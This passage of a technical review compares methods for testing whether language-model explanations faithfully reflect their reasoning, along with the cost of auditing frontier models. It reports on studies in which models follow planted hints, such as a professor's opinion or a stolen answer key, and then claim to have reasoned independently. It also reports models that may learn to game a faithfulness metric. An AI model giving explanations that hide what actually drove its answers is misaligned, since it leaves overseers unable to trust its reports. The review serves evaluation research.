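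Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation because it separates the five explanations more widely. For the larger model on ECQA with LIME, the best explanation averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05, while the cosine similarities were 0.09 and 0.08. But noise alone could produce a gap that wide. The highest and lowest of five random draws with a standard deviation of about 0.115 differ by 0.27 on average, and the Spearman correlation between two unrelated lists of 76 tokens has about that standard deviation. Running LIME twice on the same explanations would show how much of the gap is noise.

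### Two models in opposite orders

Noise on single outputs largely averages out over thousands of questions, so the two methods could still rank the models the same way. Admoni and colleagues don't discuss this, but they published the averages needed to compare the rankings. The table shows these averages multiplied by 100, with the higher score of each pair in bold. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of school science questions.

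| Dataset and comparison | LIME, 8B | LIME, 3B | Integrated gradients, 8B | Integrated gradients, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, Spearman | 18.47 | **22.28** | **41.70** | 38.72 |
| ARC-Easy, Spearman | 12.44 | **19.68** | **46.42** | 45.58 |
| ARC-Challenge, Spearman | 11.48 | **18.44** | **44.87** | 41.43 |
| ECQA, cosine | **8.18** | 1.65 | 1.67 | **2.25** |
| ARC-Easy, cosine | **14.16** | 5.86 | 1.78 | **2.04** |
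| ARC-Challenge, cosine | **16.07** | 8.29 | 1.67 | **1.90** |

When self-consistency is measured with Spearman correlation, the smaller model scores higher under LIME and the larger model scores higher under integrated gradients. Both rankings reverse with cosine similarity, and these results hold on all three datasets. Because the two methods always rank the models in opposite orders, one of them must disagree with CC-SHAP, whichever model CC-SHAP would rate higher.

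Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation can disagree because cosine depends mostly on the few largest contributions, while Spearman gives every token's rank the same weight. Suppose four tokens contribute 0.70, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to an answer. If their contributions to the explanation are 0.50, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the cosine similarity is 1.00 but the Spearman correlation is 0.20, because the three minor tokens are in reverse order. If their contributions to the explanation are instead 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24, the cosine similarity is 0.60 and the Spearman correlation is 1.00. A multiple-choice prompt contains many minor tokens, so its Spearman score may depend largely on the order of tokens that hardly affected the answer.

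Some gaps in the table are small. The Spearman gap for integrated gradients on ARC-Easy is only 0.84 points, and the cosine gaps for integrated gradients are all below 0.6. However, Admoni and colleagues also give results for held-out test questions from ECQA and ARC-Easy, and the model with the higher score is the same in all eight comparisons. The ARC-Easy gap there is 2.4 points, or about three standard errors if the reported margins are standard errors.

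A fourth dataset, CODAH, is an exception to part of the pattern. The larger model scores slightly higher there on Spearman correlation under LIME (19.97 against 19.39). Admoni and colleagues report no integrated-gradients scores for that model on this dataset, so the full comparison isn't possible.

Admoni and colleagues also ran the two methods on different builds of the models, using the Unsloth build for LIME and Meta's original release for integrated gradients. The larger model answered 71.1% of ECQA questions correctly in one build and 66.5% in the other, so at least 500 answers must have changed, although they describe the differences between builds as minor. Its accuracy differed by 4.1 to 6.5 percentage points on the three datasets, compared with 1.0 to 3.8 points for the smaller model.

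The size of the collection also suggests that the two methods were applied to separate sets of answers. The four datasets contain 21,445 questions, and the published total of 85,780 is four times that, as it would be if each model answered every question once for each method. The table's averages for LIME and integrated gradients may therefore cover different answers and explanations.

These differences could contribute to the reversal between LIME and integrated gradients. They can't explain the reversal between Spearman and cosine within one method, because both scores come from the same lists. The change in accuracy probably had little direct effect either, since the average LIME scores of correct and incorrect answers differed by no more than 1.1 points.

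A more basic limit is that the comparison covers only one pair of models. Two unrelated measures would rank a pair in opposite orders half the time, and three datasets with the same two models aren't three independent tests. The reversal shows that these methods can disagree about which model is more self-consistent, but not how often they would disagree across a larger set of models. There are also no CC-SHAP scores for these outputs, so the data can't show which method is wrong. At four minutes per example, computing those scores for 500 questions per model would take about 67 hours in total.

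### Training a model on one method's scores

Admoni and colleagues also used the scores to train the models. For each question, they paired the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman scores. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. If higher scores mean that a model's explanations rely more on what drove its answers, training on one method's scores should also raise scores under the other method.

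The table shows the change in average Spearman score for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Model and dataset | Trained and scored with LIME | Trained and scored with integrated gradients | Trained with integrated gradients, scored with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA | +2.36 | +1.14 | +0.05 |
| 3B, ECQA | +2.19 | +5.18 | −0.13 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | +2.87 | +1.54 | −0.14 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | +2.44 | +3.09 | +0.15 |

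Training on integrated gradients barely changed the LIME scores. Each score used to calculate the last column has a margin of error of about 0.5 points, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed, but a gain of two points probably would not. Admoni and colleagues report that training on LIME scores didn't reliably improve the integrated-gradients scores either. They also mention an evaluation with KernelSHAP, but they give no numbers for that evaluation or for the training on LIME scores.

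They conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance, so a model can become more consistent under one but not the other. They reject the possibility that training exploited quirks of the scoring method. They trained only on Spearman correlation, but cosine similarity also rose, and they argue that exploiting noise would have lowered cosine similarity.

This defence is weak because both scores use the same attribution lists, so a quirk that changes the lists can raise both at once. Also, the largest cosine gain, reported as 92.8%, was a rise from only 0.011 to 0.021.

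The models may instead have learned to score well on the metric. LIME tests a model on questions with many words replaced by padding, and integrated gradients tests it on blends of real and blank token vectors. Neither kind of input occurs in normal use. Choosing explanations by their LIME scores could favour texts whose probability falls in the right pattern when padding replaces words, regardless of what leads the model to produce those texts on an ordinary question.

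Under LIME, models trained on ECQA or ARC-Easy also improved on CODAH and ARC-Challenge, by 9.5% to 14.3%. Admoni and colleagues present this as evidence of generalisation, but a model that had learned LIME's quirks would also improve on new datasets and would not improve under a new attribution method.

Some of the gains also came from changes in how the model answered. When the original 3B model supplied the answers and the trained one only the explanations, the LIME gain on ECQA fell from 2.19 points to 0.13. For the 8B model, it fell only from 2.36 to 2.00. A replication on a 7B Qwen model showed almost no effect. The best and worst explanations each gained 0.04 points, and the median fell by 0.9.

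Admoni and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model to imitate the highest-scoring explanations, and its average Spearman score under LIME fell from 18.2 to 10.7. They infer that the model needs to see rejected explanations as well. But imitation should have helped at least a little if the high-scoring explanations had some recognisable quality that made them consistent.

### Controls for learning the metric

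Training on randomly chosen pairs would be a useful control, showing how much of the gain comes from the scores and how much from extra training on the model's own explanations. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control in a related experiment. They trained models to end each response with a line naming any supplied information that changed the answer, such as a user's suggestion. To label the training examples, they removed the information and asked the question again four times.

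For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on influential and non-influential information) rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where chance is 0.50. Shuffling the closing lines between examples kept accuracy at chance, so the model needed correct labels, not just practice with the format, to improve. But training on user suggestions alone made models less accurate about other kinds of information. A model can therefore learn something real that doesn't transfer, so the failure to transfer between LIME and integrated gradients doesn't prove that the models learned only the metric.

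Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar limit. They inserted a word or phrase into each question and rewarded the model for mentioning it if, and only if, it had changed the answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a dataset not used in training. After training on random words, a Llama model improved somewhat on phrases that express a user's opinion, but a Qwen model did not. Training on such phrases didn't help either model with random words. Cheah and colleagues also tested whether shortening explanations or copying the prompt explained the gains, and concluded that neither did.

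### Transfer between six other metrics

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely with a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question, used one faithfulness metric to choose the best and worst, trained the model on those, and scored it with all six metrics. Four of the metrics corrupt the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. The other two are CC-SHAP, which was too slow to use for training, and Tutek and colleagues' test, which erases reasoning steps from the model's parameters. They ran the experiments on Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

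DPO improved the target metric in 29 of 30 cases. Among the four corruption metrics, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases, so gains transfer to some extent, but the metrics are not interchangeable. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a good paraphrasing score requires the answer to stay the same after an edit, while the other three require it to change. Training on the erasure test transferred most consistently, improving the corruption metrics in 36 of 44 cases.

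One set of examples supports the idea that models can learn a metric. Sun and colleagues examined the chains of thought whose scores rose most. In eight cases, the large gain appeared only in the added-mistake test. The answers were correct before and after training, and the main change was that the reasoning shortened from an average of 899 characters to 730. An added mistake may simply have more effect on a shorter text because less of the remaining reasoning contradicts it.

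CC-SHAP rose in 53 of 59 cases, whichever metric Sun and colleagues trained on. This is only weak support for the proxies, because the average gains were small (0.004 to 0.033) and the published confidence intervals don't cover CC-SHAP. Training also raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, in every case. There was no control trained on random pairs, so the CC-SHAP gains could come from a general improvement in the models' reasoning more than from the metric used to build the pairs.

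The scores before training also allow a comparison of model rankings. Sun and colleagues don't make this comparison, so the rankings below are calculated from their published scores, with the most faithful model first.

| Metric | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
| Erasing reasoning steps | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Gemma, Qwen, Llama |
| Cutting the reasoning short | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Llama, Qwen, Gemma |
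| Filler | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Llama, Qwen, Gemma |
| Adding a mistake | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
| Paraphrasing | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |

None of the other metrics ranks the models in the same order as CC-SHAP on either dataset. Across both datasets, they agree with CC-SHAP on the order of 13 of 30 pairs of models, where unrelated metrics would agree on 15 on average. With only three models and some nearly equal scores, this is weak evidence that the metrics are unrelated, but it gives an auditor no reason to expect that one of these tests, which need less compute, will rank models as CC-SHAP does.

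## Tests that read only what the model says

The faithfulness tests that take the least compute need no attributions, gradients or output probabilities. The evaluator edits the question, asks it again, and checks whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the edit. In the sailing example, the evaluator might change "sails full" to "sails barely full". If the answer changes from "windy" to "calm" and the explanation refers to the sea but not to "barely", the explanation fails. These tests work on any model that answers questions through an API.

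### Counterfactual Edits and CC-SHAP on 11 models

Counterfactual Edits, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a test of this kind. Parcalabescu and Frank ran it on the same models and tasks as CC-SHAP. An explanation fails if an inserted word changes the answer and the explanation omits that word. It passes if it mentions the word or if no insertion changes the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank found that Counterfactual Edits agreed with CC-SHAP more often than any other test they tried. For each of 11 models on five tasks, they correlated the CC-SHAP scores of 100 examples with the pass/fail results. Among the 55 correlations, they counted 23 of at least 0.10 and 5 of −0.10 or lower. Unrelated scores would produce about nine of each, because a correlation over 100 examples varies by about 0.1 by chance. The agreement is therefore real but very weak, with an average correlation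 of 0.07.

That count covers single outputs, so we can use Parcalabescu and Frank's published averages to see whether the two tests rank models the same way. The table shows the calculation for e-SNLI, where D is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests.

| Model | Counterfactual Edits, pass rate | Rank | CC-SHAP | Rank | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 1 | −0.11 | 11 | 100 |
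| Llama 2 7B chat | 52% | 4 | 0.13 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46% | 6 | −0.08 | 9.5 | 12.25 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 47% | 5 | 0.15 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 7 | −0.08 | 9.5 | 6.25 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 60% | 2 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Falcon 7B | 12% | 11 | 0.07 | 6 | 25 |
| Falcon 7B chat | 32% | 8 | 0.16 | 2 | 36 |
| Falcon 40B | 23% | 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 25 |
| Falcon 40B chat | 29% | 9 | 0.01 | 8 | 1 |
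| GPT-2 | 58% | 3 | 0.05 | 7 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 226.5, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 226.5 / (11 × 120) = −0.03

The model that scores as most faithful on Counterfactual Edits scores as least self-consistent on CC-SHAP. The next table gives the results for all five tasks, corrected for ties, with intervals from Fisher's formula.

| Task | Average correlation within a model | Spearman correlation across models | 95% interval |
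|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.62 to 0.58 |
| Disambiguation QA | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.68 to 0.51 |
| ComVE | 0.03 | −0.54 | −0.87 to 0.14 |
| Causal judgement | 0.10 | 0.52 | −0.16 to 0.87 |
| Logical deduction | 0.08 | −0.41 | −0.82 to 0.28 |

All five intervals include zero, and they are probably too narrow, since ten of the models are base and chat versions of the same five models. But the intervals for four of the tasks exclude a correlation of 0.6 or more. Leaving out GPT-2, which is much weaker than the others, raises each correlation by no more than 0.1.

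Having only 100 examples per model doesn't explain the low correlations. A pass rate over 100 examples has a standard error of at most 5 points, while pass rates on e-SNLI range from 12% to 65%. If single CC-SHAP scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a model's average has a standard error of 0.03, also small compared with the differences between models. With that much noise, two tests that truly agreed would still correlate at about 0.9 on e-SNLI.

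An auditor may only need to know whether further training made a model's explanations better or worse. Comparing each chat model with its base version on each task gives 25 cases. CC-SHAP is higher for the chat version in 22 of them and Counterfactual Edits in 18, but the two scores change in the same direction in only 15. With these totals, we would expect about 17 matches if the tests were unrelated.

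The test that plants a hint in the prompt has the opposite pattern. Within single models, it hardly agrees with CC-SHAP. Of 50 correlations, 9 are at least 0.10 and 6 are −0.10 or lower. But across models, its average Spearman correlation with CC-SHAP over the five tasks is 0.24, compared with −0.12 for Counterfactual Edits. With 11 models, the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to choose a proxy for ranking models by how well it agrees with CC-SHAP on single outputs.

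### What the pass rate measures

A model can pass Counterfactual Edits by ignoring the inserted words:

pass rate = 1 − (share of questions where the answer changes) × (share of those where the explanation omits the word)

GPT-2 has the highest pass rate on disambiguation QA (91%) and logical deduction (82%), and Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as insensitive to the insertions. The pass rate therefore depends partly on how insensitive a model is to insertions, which has little to do with its explanations.

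*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats an unchanged answer as uninformative about faithfulness. It reports unfaithful cases both as a share of changed answers and as a share of all questions. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A changes its answer on 10 of 100 questions and omits the word in 8 of those, while model B changes its answer on 50 and omits the word in 20. Model A is unfaithful in 80% of the changed cases and model B in 40%, but across all questions the rates are 8% and 20%.

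An accurate explanation can also fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that an inserted word may make the model rely more on another part of the question. If inserting "barely" makes the model rely more on "today", an explanation that cites "today" is accurate but fails.

The mention check can also go wrong. In one of Parcalabescu and Frank's published examples, the model must pick the sentence that violates common sense. It correctly rejects the claim that lobsters live in the mountains. When the evaluator changes the other sentence to "Lobsters offensively live in the ocean", the model rejects that one instead. The example counts as faithful on the grounds that the explanation mentions the edit, but the printed explanation doesn't contain "offensively". The explanation also contradicts the model's new answer, since it says that lobsters are adapted to water and can't live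 in the mountains.

Parcalabescu and Frank also computed CC-SHAP attributions for one common-sense question before and after inserting a word. For every model except GPT-2, the attributions for the answer barely changed, while those for the explanation changed a lot. Counterfactual Edits does not detect such shifts, because it only checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

### A simplification that kept the information

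Some related tests also use the cases where the answer stays the same. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the test on 75 models from 13 families. The Counterfactual Test (CT) is the share of changed answers whose explanations mention the inserted word. The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) uses all insertions. It is the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the word and how far the word shifted the model's answer probabilities, measured as half the sum of their absolute changes. In one example, inserting "exultantly" lowers the probability of "neutral" from 100% to 2.8% and raises "contradiction" from 0% to 97.2%, a shift of 0.97.

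The phi-CCT replaces the shift with a yes or no: did the answer change? It therefore needs no probabilities. An evaluator can calculate it and the CT from four counts:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a | b |
| Answer unchanged | c | d |

CT = a / (a + b)

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[ (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ]

Here is a small invented example with six insertions, which affect the answers of two models in the same way.

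| Insertion | Shift in probabilities | Answer changed | Model P mentions it | Model Q mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.03 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.02 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.01 | no | no | no |

For model P the counts are a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 4, so the phi-CCT is 4/√40, or 0.63.

| Test | Model P | Model Q |
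|---|---|---|
| CCT | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| phi-CCT | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| CT | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The phi-CCT score is almost the same as the CCT score because nearly all the shifts are close to 0 or 1, so rounding them to "no" and "yes" loses little information. The CT reverses the order of the models because it drops the last four rows, which show that model Q mentions inserted words whether they matter or not. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can get a perfect CT score by choosing answers at random and repeating the whole question as its explanation. On the CCT and phi-CCT, a model has an expected score of zero, given enough data, if its mentions are unrelated to what changed its answers.

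Real insertions behave like those in the example. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% that sounded most natural, and evaluated 20,000 insertions per dataset. Most insertions barely changed the probabilities, and intermediate shifts were uncommon. The phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT (a correlation of about 0.96), while the CT explained 9% (about 0.30).

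However, each data point combined a model, a dataset and a prompt, so differences between datasets and prompts could account for much of the 92%. The figure therefore doesn't directly show how well the phi-CCT preserves the CCT's ranking of models on one dataset. The two tests also share the same insertions and mention checks, which raises their agreement. Still, a proxy that explains this much of the variance over so many settings is unlikely to reorder models whose CCT scores are far apart. Because the CCT is also based on mentions, the result is not evidence that the phi-CCT agrees with CC-SHAP.

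*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) also compared three measures of how much an intervention changes a model's output, and found that the choice among them made little difference. Every pair of measures had a correlation of at least 0.67 across individual generations, and the change in probability and the change in log probability ranked generations almost identically.

Zaman and Srivastava found in their experiment with edited models that probabilities are more useful for single explanations. The phi-CCT gives each explanation one of four outcomes rather than a score, so an auditor can use it to compare models but not to rank one model's outputs finely.

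### Rare changes and long explanations

The phi-CCT has a weakness that could reverse a ranking of models. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention (the same number as the CT). Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of uninfluential ones that they mention. If k is the number of insertions that change the answer divided by the number that don't, then

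phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[ (TPR × k + FPR) × ((1 − TPR) × k + 1 − FPR) ]

Phi-CCT puts models that rarely change their answers at a disadvantage. A model that mentions 60% of influential insertions and 10% of the others would score 0.50 if 20% of insertions changed its answer, but only 0.19 if 1.4% did, which is the actual rate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on ComVE. A second model that mentions 80% of influential insertions and 10% of the others is better at reporting what influences its answers, yet at a rate of 1.4% it would score 0.26, compared with the first model's 0.50 at 20%.

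When few insertions matter, the correlation also favours short explanations, because most of the inserted words that long explanations mention had no effect. Asking Qwen 2.5 to be concise raised its score. Length also complicates comparisons between base and chat models. Chat models' explanations had the highest phi-CCT on ECQA, and base models' had the highest on e-SNLI. Siegel and colleagues trace much of this difference to the human-written examples that base models imitate, which are longer than chat models' explanations on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI.

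Their remedy is a score called F-AUROC. The evaluator asks each model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plots the TPR against the FPR for each level. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, where 0.5 means that mentions carry no information and 1 is perfect. With only one point, the area is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so the two models above would score 0.75 and 0.85, which ranks them correctly. The number of influential insertions no longer affects the expected score, but it still affects how noisy the score is. Models that can adjust how much they mention when asked also score higher.

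An evaluator could also reduce the problem by choosing insertions separately for each model, so that each model's answers change equally often. Cheah and colleagues build a separate dataset for each model because an insertion that influences one may not affect another. A balance between insertions that change the answer and insertions that don't matters even more for their training reward, which a model receives whenever it mentions an insertion that influenced its answer or leaves out one that didn't. If only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, a model that never mentioned them would receive the reward 98.6% of the time.

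Such tests can also take more computation than they seem to. Siegel and colleagues needed an average of 40 GPU-hours for 20,000 insertions, or about 7 seconds each. If 1.4% of insertions change the answer, finding one changed answer takes about 71 insertions, or more than eight minutes of GPU time.

Within each model family, larger models scored as more faithful on F-AUROC, and scores on all the tests rose with accuracy. Siegel and colleagues warn that these patterns may not hold when a model has an incentive to conceal its real reasons. On common-sense questions, the reason that sounds most plausible to people is often the real one, so a model trained to sound plausible may be faithful by accident.

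Like leave-one-out, the tests also can't reveal a reason that duplicates one already in the question, because they insert one word at a time. The mention check looks for the inserted word or another form of it, so it misses synonyms and counts "this detail is irrelevant" as a mention. Siegel and colleagues tried using a language model to check mentions instead, but early results suggested that it would introduce its own errors.

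### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the choice of mention check can matter. The data are 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. In every trace, the model had switched from its original answer to a wrong one suggested by a hint. Young classified the same traces in three ways:

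- A pattern matcher searched for phrases such as "Stanford professor" or "previous conversation". It cost nothing to run.
- A mixed pipeline accepted every trace that the matcher had caught and sent the rest to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. Young counts its extra cost as zero.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace, for a total of $48.99.

The table gives the percentage of traces that each method classified as faithful.

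| Model | Pattern matcher | Pipeline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
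| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All traces | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B is first under the pipeline and seventh under the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The Spearman correlation between these two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.90, and 15 of the 66 pairs of models are reversed. The correlation between matcher and judge, calculated from the same table, is 0.63, with 17 pairs reversed. The matcher and the pipeline rank the models almost identically (correlation 0.99), so adding the panel made little difference to the order. Each model has at least 554 traces, which keeps the standard errors to about 2 points, so sampling noise can't explain the largest changes in rank.

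The bottom of the ranking is stable across pipelines and judges, but the model ranked most faithful changes. Young's companion study of the same traces, *Lie to Me* (2026), nevertheless describes the relative rankings as stable across both.

Young attributes the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". The matcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The judge is prompted to check whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning needs it to reach the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and says that this analysis also leads to B. The matcher counts this as faithful, but the judge does not.

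According to *Lie to Me*, the panel had the same prompt as the judge. But it received only the traces the matcher had missed, and the matcher alone accounts for about 90% of the pipeline's faithful verdicts. The pipeline therefore mostly tests for mentions, despite its panel of language models.

Young calls both readings defensible, but the judge's criterion seems closer to faithfulness for these traces. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false, even if the model also mentions the professor. However, each model answered each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed for other reasons. Some of the judge's classifications are also debatable, such as counting the phrase "expected format" as an acknowledgement of a hint hidden in the question's metadata. Without human labels, we can't tell how often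 each method is right.

The size of the problem depends on the hint. The middle columns of the next table count the traces that only one of the two methods classified as faithful.

| Hint | Only the pipeline | Only the judge | Gap in faithfulness rate (points) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 883 | 2 | 43.4 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 267 | 52 | 33.1 | 0.11 |
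| An answer key in the metadata | 151 | 297 | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 313 | 230 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| A stolen answer key | 432 | 141 | 9.0 | 0.35 |

For the grader hint, the two methods disagree on 543 of 2,829 traces, but the disagreements mostly cancel out in the average. For the professor hint, almost all the disagreements are in the same direction. In the extreme case of Qwen3.5-27B, the judge classified 96.4% of traces with the grader hint as faithful, but only 24.2% of those with the professor hint. The model often mentions the professor hint and then claims to have worked out the answer itself.

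The pipeline is also a poor filter for choosing traces to examine. It flagged 1,069 of the 3,115 traces that the judge classified as unfaithful, about a third. The judge classified 60% of all flagged traces as unfaithful, and 96% of those flagged for the professor hint. An auditor could use the pipeline to find flagrant omissions of that hint but not to conclude that the remaining traces are faithful.

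Keyword lists can produce both false negatives and false positives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that keywords miss paraphrases such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". Its lists also include "sequence" and "source", which could easily appear in an ordinary answer about genetics or history. Results also depend on which text the evaluator searches. In *Lie to Me*, keywords for the hint appeared in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. For Seed-1.6-Flash the figures were 59.5% and 29.8%, so the ranking of the two models reverses when the evaluator searches only the final answers.

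Young's published figures for the matcher are somewhat inconsistent. Its rates by hint type average about 82% when weighted by the number of traces, but its rates by model average 74.4%. The matcher's correlation of 0.63 is therefore less certain than the pipeline's.

The judge also cost about half a cent per trace, a small addition to an experiment that had already required 41,832 model runs. Replacing it with a free matcher would save little money and change which model looks best.

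The mix of hints affects the ranking even when the judge stays the same. The overall rates give more weight to the hints that changed a model's answers most often, and these differ between models. If all five hints count equally, Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh to third in the judge's scores and GPT-OSS-120B falls from second to fifth. Evaluators should therefore calculate a rate for each hint and combine the rates with the same weights for every model.

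## What an audit of a frontier model costs and how to spend the budget

Suppose an auditor wants CC-SHAP scores for 12 models on five tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. At the four minutes per example that Parcalabescu and Frank report, the 60,000 examples would take 4,000 machine-hours, or about five and a half months on one machine. Their full set of tests took 6 to 36 hours per model and task for 100 examples, depending on model size and text length. At that rate, running every test in the same audit would take 3,600 to 21,600 machine-hours.

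Those times come from running models with at most 40 billion parameters on short texts. Frontier models are much larger, and auditing them involves reasoning traces that can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Scaling the estimate up

Companies don't disclose the sizes of their frontier models, so any estimate depends on guesses. The table below assumes that:

- a frontier model uses 200 billion parameters for each token
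- a question has 100 tokens, and the evaluator scores the answer and the explanation in the same passes
- a GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour
- attention and the writing of the original outputs add nothing

| What the evaluator scores | Masked inputs per example | GPU-hours for 60,000 examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter models, 100-token explanations | 201 | 110 | $320 |
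| Frontier models, 100-token explanations | 201 | 2,700 | $8,000 |
| Frontier models, 20,000-token traces, masking only the question | 201 | 270,000 | $810,000 |
| The same, also masking the trace in 200 passages | 601 | 810,000 | $2.4 million |
| The same, masking every token of question and trace | 40,201 | 54 million | $160 million |

The first row is far below 4,000 hours because the published running time includes much besides arithmetic. If the auditor's software is as slow as Parcalabescu and Frank's seems to have been, all these figures are several times too low. The figures are proportional to the number of active parameters, so the third row would be 67,000 GPU-hours for a model with 50 billion and 1.3 million for one with a trillion. Attention could add as much as a third at 20,000 tokens.

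Text length affects the amount of work here more than model size does. If the evaluator masks only the question, the work grows in proportion to the length of the trace. If the evaluator also masks every token of the trace, doubling its length quadruples the work, because there are twice as many passes and each is twice as long.

A large company can afford to mask only the question, but the full trace stays visible when the evaluator scores the answer. Because the trace usually contains the conclusion, masking the question hardly changes the answer's probability, and normalising the tiny differences produces a list that is mostly noise. For long traces, the 200-passage version is therefore the more sensible reference, although it is not quite CC-SHAP because it attributes the answer to passages of reasoning as well as to words in the question. The stand-in models behind most of AttriBoT's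 speedups would reduce the cost, but they can't be used to rank the large models.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor with unlimited money may still lack the access that a method needs.

| Access | What the evaluator can run |
|---|---|
| Text only | Planted hints, inserted words and mention checks, including the phi-CCT |
| Probabilities of any text the evaluator supplies | CC-SHAP, leave-one-out, Shapley estimates from fewer masks |
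| Gradients | Gradient attribution, integrated gradients, relevance propagation |
| Internal activations and weights | Activation patching, erasing reasoning steps, text descriptions of activations |

An evaluator who can see only a model's text output could estimate an answer's probability by asking each masked question many times. With 25 repetitions, the standard error is up to 0.10, which is larger than most single tokens' contributions. The repetitions also raise the number of calls for a 100-token question from 201 to 5,025. The method doesn't work for explanations, because a model will almost never write the same 100 tokens twice. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on Shapley values for language models, suggests recording only whether the most likely token changes, but warns that this makes the attributions much rougher.

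*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* also reports that the APIs for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude gave no token probabilities, while those for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave them only for the few most likely tokens. Newer models have since replaced these, and providers can change what their APIs expose with any release, so an auditor should check the documentation for the exact model before planning a test.

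A short list of likely tokens may be enough for the answer to a multiple-choice question, which has few options, but it is rarely enough for an explanation. If the evaluator masks "sails", "wind" may drop off the list, leaving its probability unknown. CC-SHAP also needs the probability of an explanation that already exists, so it can't be run through an API that reports probabilities only for newly generated text.

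A company could solve this without handing over any weights by offering a scoring service that takes a masked question and a fixed continuation and returns the log probability of each token in the continuation. An auditor who can negotiate only one thing beyond ordinary API access should probably ask for this service.

### What outside assessors get

Some assessors now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six METR employees, who have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them but can require some redactions.

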